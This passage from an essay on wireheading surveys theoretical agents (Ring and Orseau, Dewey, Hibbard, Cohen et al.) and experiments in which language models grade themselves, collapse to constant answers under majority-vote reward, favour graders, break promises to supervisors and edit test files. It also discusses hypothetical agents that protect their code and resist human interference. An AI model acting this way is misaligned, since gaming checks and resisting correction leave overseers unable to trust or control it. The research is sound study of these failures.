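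The goal seeker uses the box because faking is quicker. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountain top. Establishing that it has seen the view takes three observations, and climbing takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the fake is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$ and the climb at most $2^{-10}$. The agent will fake the view once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. If climbing took only three steps, this argument would give the agent no reason to cheat.

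The prediction seeker aims to avoid surprises, but the world is full of them, so it programs the box to show something monotonous, such as an endless row of zeros, which it can predict perfectly. It makes some mistakes before it learns that the box exists, but far fewer than it would make while learning how the whole world works.

The knowledge seeker, by contrast, learns most when its expectations fail, and it can learn nothing about the world beyond the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. While it watches the box, it can only narrow the possibilities to worlds that contain a box, so it avoids the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version of the agent that already knows how the world will respond, and they claim only that it will not use the box consistently. They expect much the same behaviour from the version that has to learn how the world responds.

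More careful self-modification would not stop the other three agents from using the box. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, would use the box too. If the agent's utility function counts faked inputs, a proof that using the box increases expected utility is easy to find.

### Agents that can lose their code

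In the second part of the paper, Ring and Orseau put each agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and overwrite it. The agent now also proposes the code for its next self, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. Unlike in the first part, an agent can effectively die, by turning into a program that no longer pursues its goal.

The survival agent, defined for comparison, has a utility of 1 while its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. In a simple case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learner with only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still get information about the world from the rest of the observation.

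An optimal reinforcement learner gives itself a reward of 1 at every step if its code is intact, and gets 0 if the environment has replaced that code. This reward is the same as the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. The task the reward was meant to encourage no longer affects the learner's choices, and the environment matters to it only because the environment might overwrite its code.

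This equivalence holds only if the simpleton receives little reward. In the Simpleton Gambit, described in the last section, the simpleton receives maximal utility forever, so a reinforcement learner would have no reason to refuse the offer. A reinforcement learner therefore protects its stream of reward, and protects its code only if losing the code would stop that reward. Ring and Orseau think their special case has wider implications, which is plausible because most ways of damaging a real machine would also cut off its reward.

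A survival agent can also be very timid. Suppose that each time the agent tries a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

To use the box, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their real observations, which leaves them unable to see danger coming. The goal seeker might hide, remove threats or negotiate with them until it is safe, and only then start faking its observations. Or it might achieve its goal without the box, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction seeker needs information to stay alive, but every look at the world risks a wrong prediction.

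The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, and this makes it more cautious. But an agent can be safe and learn nothing new, so it also has to keep interacting with the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. That seems too generous, because even when the agent behaves as designed, its goal is to learn as much as possible, regardless of what happens to anyone while it learns.

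### How noise misleads the knowledge seeker

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) later pointed out a more technical weakness, which is that the knowledge seeker's good behaviour depends on the box being unable to produce random observations. In Ring and Orseau's model, every candidate world is a program with definite outputs, so a surprise always rules some candidates out. A random observation can be surprising without ruling anything out. For example, anyone who watches twenty tosses of a fair coin sees a sequence that had a probability of about one in a million, but learns nothing about coins.

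*AIXIjs* includes a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", in which a tile beside the agent's starting point emits random observations. Two kinds of knowledge seeker that look for unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the tile indefinitely. A third kind, which values changes in its own beliefs, explores normally because noise doesn't change its beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) draws the same distinction between seeking entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and seeking information about which world the agent is in.

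All four agents are consequentialists with the same planning ability, and each can use the box without penalty. They differ in how their utility functions treat observations. For the reinforcement learner, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker, a forged observation counts as much as a real one. The knowledge seeker treats observations as evidence, and one it has forged gives it little information about anything but itself. Premise 2 is therefore true of an agent whose utility function takes as its input a signal the agent can set, but it does not follow from consequentialism alone. Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score the agent's model of the world, are an attempt to protect agents with other goals from wireheading too.

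### Does reward become a trained system's aim?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner pursues reward because they defined its utility as reward. Engineers who train a neural network do not usually define its goal this way. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system's weights to make whatever led to a high reward more likely. This can happen without the system predicting the reward or caring about it.

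Suppose a technician trains a robot to fold laundry by sending it a reward each time it folds a shirt. The training algorithm strengthens whatever was active in the robot's network just before the reward, such as recognising a collar or lining up the sleeves. If the robot was not thinking about reward, the algorithm does not strengthen any thought about reward. If the robot later works out that the rewards come from the technician's tablet and that it could press the button itself, it will judge this plan by the preferences that training has given it, which are about shirts. Pressing the button would fold no shirts and would retrain the robot to press buttons, so it declines, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill.

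Training selects for systems that get high reward, but it need not eventually produce a system that wants reward, because it selects equally for wanting anything that reliably accompanies reward. If folded shirts and reward always arrive together, a robot that wants folded shirts scores as well as one that wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

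Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries its options thoroughly, including the disastrous ones. A robot that has never pressed the button, and does not want to, does not meet this assumption.

The argument is weakest for language models. It depends on thoughts about reward being absent early in training, but a language model has read about reward, graders and machines that cheat before its reinforcement learning begins. So it may have such thoughts from the start, and training can then strengthen them.

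Steven Byrnes offers a different reason for caution in *Reward button alignment*. He considers an AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. It chooses plans using a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good each situation is. After the AI carries out a plan, the value function moves closer to the reward the AI received. Byrnes compares a reward button to an addictive drug. People become addicted by taking drugs, not merely by knowing that they exist, and the AI likewise needs a few "hits" of the button before it wants more.

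Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 10, the AI values folding shirts at 6, and each experience of an action moves the AI's estimate of its reward halfway towards the reward received. The AI has never experienced the button, so its estimate for pressing it is 0, and it keeps folding. If someone presses the button once, the estimate rises to 5, which is still below 6. A second press raises it to 7.5, and from then on the AI prefers the button. Wireheading is an attractor for such a learner, which may never start wireheading but will not stop once it does.

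Byrnes expects this to need few repetitions, just as one delicious meal is enough to make someone plan a return to the restaurant. He says the AI should be able to see the button being pressed, so that it learns what to want, and that its other drives should be weak or absent so that they do not outweigh its desire for the button press. A commenter objected that drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and that a clever AI might similarly work to remove its new desire. Byrnes replied that addicts want this because they have other preferences, and that his proposal would switch off the AI's other preferences beforehand.

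An AI of this kind wants the button pressed, which is slightly different from wanting the reward number that follows. It might have no interest in the wire behind the wall. But Byrnes expects it to seize the button if it can and stop people from interfering, so he calls the plan terrible. Seizing the button to collect unearned reward is wireheading by the definition in the first section, whatever the AI's motive.

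Byrnes and the defenders of the laundry robot both think that a learner judges the button by its current values, and that pressing it would change those values. They disagree about how likely a learner is to get its first rewards from the button, through exploration, accident or someone's design, and about whether it will have other strong values by then. Ring and Orseau's agent can choose to wirehead without any such experience, because it plans directly for the reward it predicts.

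### Language models that grade themselves

The most direct test is to give a model control of its own reward and see how training changes its behavior. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting first prove that the best policy is always to tamper if tampering always yields a reward of 1 and honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Each time the model tampers instead of working, it gains at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, and it loses no later reward because it can still tamper at the next step.

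They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model did the task, and its reward was its true score.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward.
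- In the "self-grade" condition, the grade the model gave itself was its reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the model set its own reward. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both reward and accuracy were about 0.20. The gap between self-assigned grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

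Part of that gap is ordinary overconfidence. In the honest condition, where inflating a grade gained nothing, the gap for summaries was still about 0.55, so control over reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Models in that condition barely inflated their grades for arithmetic and film reviews. When Mistral graded itself, it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

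This is wireheading in the sense of seizing the reward channel, since the model writes the reward itself, but it is weaker evidence about the model's aims. The training algorithm reinforces whatever precedes a high reward, which here is writing a high grade. A model could acquire this habit without knowing that the grade was its reward. Accuracy also didn't affect the reward in the self-grade condition, so the models never had to choose between being accurate and getting a high reward. The experiment confirms that models will learn a tampering action through training if it is always available, which both sides of the dispute about aims would expect.

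Some training methods give models less obvious control over their own reward. When nobody has the correct answers, developers can ask a model the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward each attempt that agrees with it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's self-assigned reward suddenly jumped after prolonged training of this kind, while its accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every question.

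*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that learned to do this. After 846 training steps on science questions, it answered 0 to every question and earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. Asked how much sucrose a solution required, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. This behavior resembles that of Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, which is satisfied by an endless row of zeros.

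*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that training on a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, training will tend to make it give the wrong answer every time. Researchers have devised safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. But according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

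Majority voting is a borderline case of wireheading. The vote-counting program works as written and the model does not interfere with it, so by Africa and Ting's distinction the fault is a badly chosen measure. But the measure depends only on the model's own output, so the model is in much the same position as an agent with a delusion box.

### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

None of these experiments shows whether a model has come to aim at reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test for something close to this, which they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without doing this. Such a model behaves just like a reward seeker as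 long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

To change a model's belief, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that treated the new belief as fact. In one set of documents, the grader favoured one style of Python code and users favoured another. A second set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. Including the users' opposite preference mattered because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it to please them.

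If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model shows a feature $f$ when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party does not, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive number means the model favours the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users scored slightly in favour of the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

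They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later models were just better at absorbing documents of any kind.

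In a more serious test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the reverse. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. The gap was smaller for an early snapshot, which broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

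The late model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. Its behavior changed much more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite.

This is evidence against the strong claim that reward never becomes part of what a trained system aims at. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Models also show other signs of representing their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

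A model that does what its grader prefers is not necessarily wireheading, because it may still finish the task and it leaves the scoring machinery alone. It may also please its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. To show that reward was the final aim, an experiment would have to find models that reliably chose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

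### From gaming a test to tampering with it

In programming tasks, the reward often comes from running tests on the model's code. A model games these tests if it writes code that passes them without solving the general problem. If it edits the tests themselves, it has changed the program that computes its reward, which is one of the four acts the first section called wireheading. In an early study, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on milder kinds of cheating and found that the models did go on to rewrite their own reward function, but very rarely.

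More recently, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed, however the model had obtained it. Both learned to get the reward by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far these models followed the grader on a point of Python style unrelated to cheating. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that tampered. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

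The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something broader than one way of cheating. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, from exploiting a weakness in one task to pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward. The small effect on Kimi is harder to interpret. The documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company, and Redwood's researchers had also noticed that Kimi was slower to start cheating.

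It is less clear whether the tendency extends beyond graders to bad behaviour in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks with a baseline version. Both scored 0% on the main measure of misaligned behaviour. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the version that cheated, which they regard as a possible early warning.

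## Can a goal be about the world rather than the agent's record of it?

Most of Ring and Orseau's agents deceive themselves because their utility functions depend only on their observations. A natural reply is that these agents have the wrong goals. A machine whose goal is paperclips rather than reports of paperclips gains nothing from a false report, so premise 2 fails for it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* relies on this distinction. It sets aside reinforcement learners, which may hijack their own reward, and considers only future machines whose utility functions assign value to states of affairs.

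Sceptics answer that a machine can compare its plans only with something in its own memory, not with the world directly, and that it may be able to change that memory too.

### Dewey's observation-utility agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, contrasted agents that maximise reward with what he called observation-utility maximisers. These have a utility function $U$ that scores whole histories of actions and observations. At step $k$ such an agent chooses

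$$a_k^*=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{<k}a_k)\,U(h_m)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is again the history so far and $h_m$ is a complete history up to some final step $m$. No reward arrives from outside.

Suppose a greenhouse robot has a program that counts the ripe tomatoes its camera shows in the basket. Like the hedonistic agent, a reward maximiser would rewire the program to report a huge number. An observation-utility maximiser picks the tomatoes, because its decision rule uses current-goal evaluation, running the current program on each predicted history.

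The program still reads the camera, though, so a photograph of a full basket taped over the lens would raise the count. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker also scored its own observations, and it used the delusion box. Dewey's histories include actions, so a designer could write a $U$ that ignores whatever the camera shows after the robot has touched it. But the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

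Dewey also argued that any agent can be written in this form, by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent was going to do anyway. A reward maximiser, for example, is an observation-utility maximiser whose $U$ adds up the rewards it observes. So the form alone does not prevent wireheading, and whether an agent wireheads depends on the choice of $U$.

Because a good $U$ is hard to write by hand, Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of candidates and a rule for learning which is right:

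$$a_k^*=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{<k}a_k)\sum_U P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

Here $P(U\mid h_m)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged the future by its present mixture of goals, it would value either destination at 0.5 even after checking, so checking would only lose it 0.1. Dewey's formula uses the probabilities the drone will have after it checks, so checking and then delivering to the right place is worth 0.9.

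The drone resembles the hedonistic agent, which judges by its later goals, but the drone's rule linking evidence to goals stays the same throughout. As long as that rule is well-behaved, the drone cannot deliberately make "home" more likely to be the right answer. It expects to find the customer at home half the time, no matter how it checks.

A badly chosen rule lets the agent influence the answer. If home is easier to reach, and under the rule the customer's tap on a "home" button settles the answer, the drone gains by hiding the "work" button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that manipulate their own learning in this way. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew of general agents with the necessary features.

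### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* addresses the problem of an agent that fools its own sensors, for example by putting a photograph over a camera lens. Hibbard uses the example of his dogs, which are out of his sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. This judgement is about the dogs in his mental model of the world, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong. A film may fool his senses, but he doesn't revise his beliefs about the real world because he knows that films are make-believe.

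An agent built on this pattern first infers a model $q$ of its environment, choosing the one that best balances simplicity against fit with its history $h$. It then calculates utility from the model:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $z$ is one possible account of what has been going on behind the observations, $P(z\mid h,q)$ is its probability, and $u_q(h,z)$ is how good things are if that account is true.

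One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a world of three on-off switches, two of which the agent can see. The hidden switch always takes the position that the first visible switch had one step earlier. That visible switch follows a fixed pattern, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of going the other way. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly names the hidden switch's position. It also has a delusion box, which lets it make its view of the visible switches show anything it likes.

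If the hidden switch has probability $p$ of being on under the model, the agent's best guess has an expected utility of $\max(p,1-p)$. With a clear view, the agent names the position it last saw on the first switch and scores 1 every time. If it fakes its view, it has to predict the hidden switch from its last true observation while unseen deviations accumulate, and after a hundred steps its guess would be right only about 66% of the time. Faking therefore lowers its expected utility, so the agent leaves the box alone.

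Hibbard's general reason is that this kind of agent does better when it can estimate the state of the world more accurately, so it has to keep observing. This reason does not apply in a world without chance events, where an agent that has learned a perfect model no longer needs to observe anything. Hibbard says that he demonstrates the idea by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

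*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general result. It divides the agent's state into an inner state, which describes how things are, and a self-delusion setting, which distorts what the agent perceives. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself. The result covers only direct wireheading, so an agent still learning its utility function might shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy, as the sandwich drone did by hiding a button. Hibbard told the researchers that he considered his functions different in spirit from theirs.

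A model-based agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard responded to this worry by arguing that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting yourself. That is a fair answer for crude mistakes, which experience tends to expose, but it doesn't address a model that predicts every observation correctly and still doesn't distinguish what the designers care about from a measurement of it.

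### If the goal is inside the agent, can the agent satisfy it there?

Both designs store the goal in the machine, which is part of the world. An old objection is that the machine could satisfy this goal by altering it. Commenters on an internet forum argued about this using a paperclip maker in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. These rules produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and allow patterns large enough to work as computers.

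The paperclip maker is a program running on one of these computers. It contains a complete description of the grid, including itself, and searches for a number $N$ that would lead to many paperclips if the program output it. When it finds one, it writes $N$ to a register connected to machinery on the grid, then halts.

A critic argued that such a program is searching for an action that makes a test inside it come out true. Making paperclips would do this, but so would changing the test or the data it reads. Aiming a single glider at the cells that store the test could take much less work than filling the grid with paperclips. The critic's argument doesn't require the program to enjoy this. If the altered test counts as success, wireheading is a correct solution, and the designer's dislike of it gives the program no reason to reject it.

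The program's defender replied that the program's goal does not refer to any place inside the computer. Suppose $N=17$ builds a factory that makes 10,000 paperclips, while $N=23$ launches a glider that rewrites the test to accept anything. When the program evaluates 23, it calculates that no paperclips would result. That fails the current test, so the program moves on to the next number without considering what the rewritten test would return. Another commenter added that a map of the world can show an event and the map's own picture of that event separately, so a goal can refer to one without the other.

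The critic then asked whether the agent could distinguish two states of the world that look the same on its map. This is the stronger objection, because an agent occupies only a small part of its universe and its map has to leave out most of the detail. The critic gave the example of copying a dying friend's mind into a robot body, which some people's maps would show as the friend surviving and others' as a substitute replacing the friend. The critic granted that someone could hand-code a program that knew all the rules of the Game of Life and never wireheaded, but thought this was no more relevant than a thermostat that doesn't wirehead, because the worry was about systems that learn and improve themselves.

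The paperclip maker is a counterexample to the claim that an agent always has a reason to tamper with a goal stored inside it. Only an agent that acts to raise an internal reading, as the hedonistic agent does, has such a reason.

The example shows less about agents that act repeatedly. The paperclip maker halts after one output, so later damage to its memory cannot affect its choices. An agent that keeps acting has to consult its stored test each time, and it will use whatever it finds there, even if the test has been damaged. The defender suggested that the program's one action could be to build a successor designed to affect the world, but acknowledged that this unsatisfyingly passed the problem on, because nobody yet understood exactly how such machines should sense and modify themselves. Current-goal evaluation is part of the answer, since an agent that foresees the damage has a reason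 to protect its test. But an agent that has to observe the world, as the paperclip maker does not, may still mistake a faked observation for success.

Tampering might also begin in one part of an agent. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes a hypothetical AI with separate modules for suggesting plans, predicting their results, scoring those results and choosing the highest-scoring plan. If the choosing module became very good at obtaining high scores, it might pick plans that cause the scoring module to give inflated scores in future. A commenter asked why anyone would train the choosing module to improve future scores when its job is to make the best choice now. This objection seems good if designers can limit the module's training to the present choice.

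### The box and the camera

The Game of Life program has a complete description of its world from the start. Most useful machines will have to learn about theirs, and Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that learning brings the problem back.

In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. This sets aside the difficulty of measuring goodness. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Replacing the box with economic data sent over the internet would change little, because some physical system would still have to carry the number to the agent.

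The agent can form two hypotheses from its past experience about where its reward comes from. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two predict the same rewards while the camera has a clear view of the box, so the agent can't tell from any amount of ordinary experience which is correct.

The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows $b$, the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability $p$, and the test costs $c$. The expected gain in reward from one step of testing is

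$$p(1-b)-c$$

With $b=0.6$, $p=0.1$ and $c=0.01$, the gain is 0.03, even though the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is probably false. If the paper works, the agent can leave it there. Over 1,000 steps, a 10% chance of an extra 0.4 per step is worth about 40, compared with the 0.01 lost on the test.

The test also has a predictable result. The reward comes through the camera, so the agent receives 1. This refutes the box hypothesis, which predicted 0.6. The designers might notice the paper and enter a reward of 0 by hand, but the agent would only learn that its reward also depends on what they type.

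Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions, which are roughly these:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally when it is uncertain.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
- Testing between the hypotheses is cheap, whichever of them is true.
- An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
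- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the camera and learns that covering it works. The last two concern what happens when people try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about what an agent can achieve fails for systems with only a few permitted actions. It adds that internet access could give an advanced system many more. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. An agent that has covered the camera wants to keep it covered, and it can always use more resources to make interference a little less likely.

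Cohen and his colleagues describe an agent that explicitly predicts reward and chooses actions to maximise it. Critics have replied that a trained system may not aim at reward, as with the laundry robot in the last section, but this reply does not apply to an agent of that kind.

Another reply, from de Font Reaulx, rejects the assumption about bias and proposes treating reward signals as information about value, not as value itself. A hidden quantity $\theta$ determines what is basically valuable, and the agent pursues what is valuable, using rewards as evidence about $\theta$. If such an agent knows it has covered the camera, the resulting 1 gives it no information about $\theta$. The proposal would make the agent something like Dewey's value learner, and it needs the same kind of protection, because someone has to specify how rewards count as evidence about $\theta$. An agent that started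 with the wrong specification could still learn to value the camera reading. Hibbard offers some evidence that a learner can have the right kind of goal. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. Since other people do become addicts, this shows only that such goals are possible.

Hear This Idea also discusses designs that might avoid the problem. A myopic agent cares only about its next reward, so it has no reason to spend several steps preparing to cover the camera. An agent that imitates people does not plan for reward at all. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers people's goals from their behaviour, also looks promising. However, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe a similar failure in approximate versions of a related approach.

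A risk-averse agent could judge each action by its worst result among the hypotheses it considers plausible. In the example, covering the camera yields $1-0.01=0.99$ on the camera hypothesis and $0.6-0.01=0.59$ on the box hypothesis. The agent therefore values covering the camera at 0.59 and leaves it alone, which yields 0.6. This works only while the box hypothesis remains plausible. If a smudge on the lens once made the camera misread the number, and the agent noticed that its reward followed the misreading, its caution would no longer stop it from covering the camera. Cohen says in the interview that he has found it tricky to get pessimistic reinforcement learning to work in practice.

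### The pointer problem

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, designers already have a program that evaluates outcomes correctly. An agent built to maximise the program's output has a reason to tamper with the program, but an agent that uses the program to evaluate its plans, as Dewey proposed, does not.

Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A waiter who wants the plate to match whatever is written on the order slip can succeed by rewriting the slip, but a waiter who has read the slip and wants to bring the customer soup gains nothing by changing it. Demski thinks punishing an agent for tampering, or making it believe tampering is impossible, is the wrong approach to the easy problem, because a better evaluation rule makes both unnecessary. If he is right, premise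 4 is false for this kind of wireheading.

The hard problem arises when nobody can write the evaluation program. Suppose designers want a machine to satisfy a particular person. If its goal is for the person to report satisfaction, it may manipulate the person into being easy to please. The designers meant something else by "satisfy", but they cannot state it precisely enough for the machine to evaluate plans by it. Demski knows of no rule change that removes this problem the way observation-utility agents remove the easy one. He adds that the easy problem can become the hard one if the evaluation program is so difficult to compute that the agent is uncertain of its own utility function's output.

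Cohen makes a similar point in the interview when his host asks why designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better. He replies that the agent has actions and observations, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. The point is somewhat weaker now that language models respond fairly sensibly to such sentences, but this ability does not show that a model's choices aim at what the designers meant.

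Hibbard's design also has the hard problem. His agent has to learn its model, so its designers must describe what they value before the model exists and hope the description matches something in it. In the switch world the description is "the variable you cannot observe", which works because there is only one such variable. Hibbard acknowledges that a description might match nothing, or more than one thing. He thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to avoid this, and suggests a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, with images and text to help the agent recognise him.

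But suppose that John Smith's medical chart agreed with his health throughout the agent's training. The learned model may contain both, and the description "John Smith's health" could end up referring to the chart. The agent would then have an accurate model and no interest in deceiving itself, but it would have a good reason to falsify the chart. This is the same problem as in the box and camera example, except that here the mistake lies in matching a description to the model. Hibbard's result guarantees that the agent will want to know the true state of whatever its goal refers to, which here is the chart.

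A description might also refer to something that does not exist. *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is ought* argues that human brains model the world as if it contained a thing called "our values" and try to learn about it in the usual way, but this does not imply that the thing exists. The post compares this to a reasoner that is built to believe it lives in the Game of Life but is connected to a webcam. The reasoner will try to work out where the gliders are, although its surroundings contain none.

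The same difficulty affects de Font Reaulx's proposal that agents learn about basic value from reward. In one example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and de Font Reaulx argues that we can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. Whether anything makes Kurt's picture of holiness accurate is a separate question. If nothing is holy, a machine built to pursue what Kurt pursues could have an excellent evaluation rule and an accurate camera and still have nothing in the world to aim at.

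## Should an agent choose its beliefs by their consequences?

An agent with a well-chosen goal and accurate sensors can still fool itself if it chooses its beliefs for their effects. If premise 1 of the argument covers changes of belief, a consequentialist will adopt whichever belief has the best results, whether or not it is true.

### Why the choice is circular

To find out which belief would have the best results, an agent has to predict what would happen if it held each one. It makes those predictions using beliefs it already has. Written like the expected-utility formula in the first section, the choice is

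$$b^*=\arg\max_b\sum_o P(o\mid b)\,U(o)$$

where $b$ is a belief the agent might adopt and $P(o\mid b)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if it does. But $P$ is also made up of the agent's beliefs. If the agent chose $P$ for its good effects too, it needed some earlier set of probabilities to tell it what those effects would be. The chain has to end in beliefs that the agent holds for some other reason, such as that the evidence supports them.

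Suppose a café owner thinks there is a 30% chance that her business is failing. If she persuades herself that it is healthy, she will sleep better, which is worth 5 to her. But if it is failing, she will not cut her costs in time and will lose 100. By her present beliefs, the comforting belief is worth $5-0.3\times100=-25$, so she should not adopt it. If she had already adopted it, though, she would see no chance of failure, so she would value the belief at 5 and keep it. She would also have no reason to check her accounts, which might change her mind.

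This argument shows that an agent can't choose all its beliefs for their effects, but not that it should never choose one that way. The athlete in the first section might work out honestly that confidence would make her faster, and then find a way to become confident. The argument also shows why choosing even one belief this way is risky, since an agent that adopts a false belief may lose the information it would need to discover that this was a mistake.

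Vinding makes a related argument about moral views. His pure consequentialist gives weight only to having the best consequences. An inconsistency in this view would be a reason to give it up, but if the view is consistent, nothing that follows from it can refute it, so a person who accepts nothing else can never find out that it is wrong. To find that out, she would also have to give weight to an independent value, such as open inquiry. Vinding argues that a consequentialist who adopted such a value because doing so has the best consequences would no longer be a pure consequentialist.

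His argument assumes that holding a view one could not possibly refute is dogmatic, and a committed consequentialist may reject that assumption. The café owner's mistake is easier to show, because if her café is failing, it will close whatever she believes.

### Taylor's dialogue and the vaccine case

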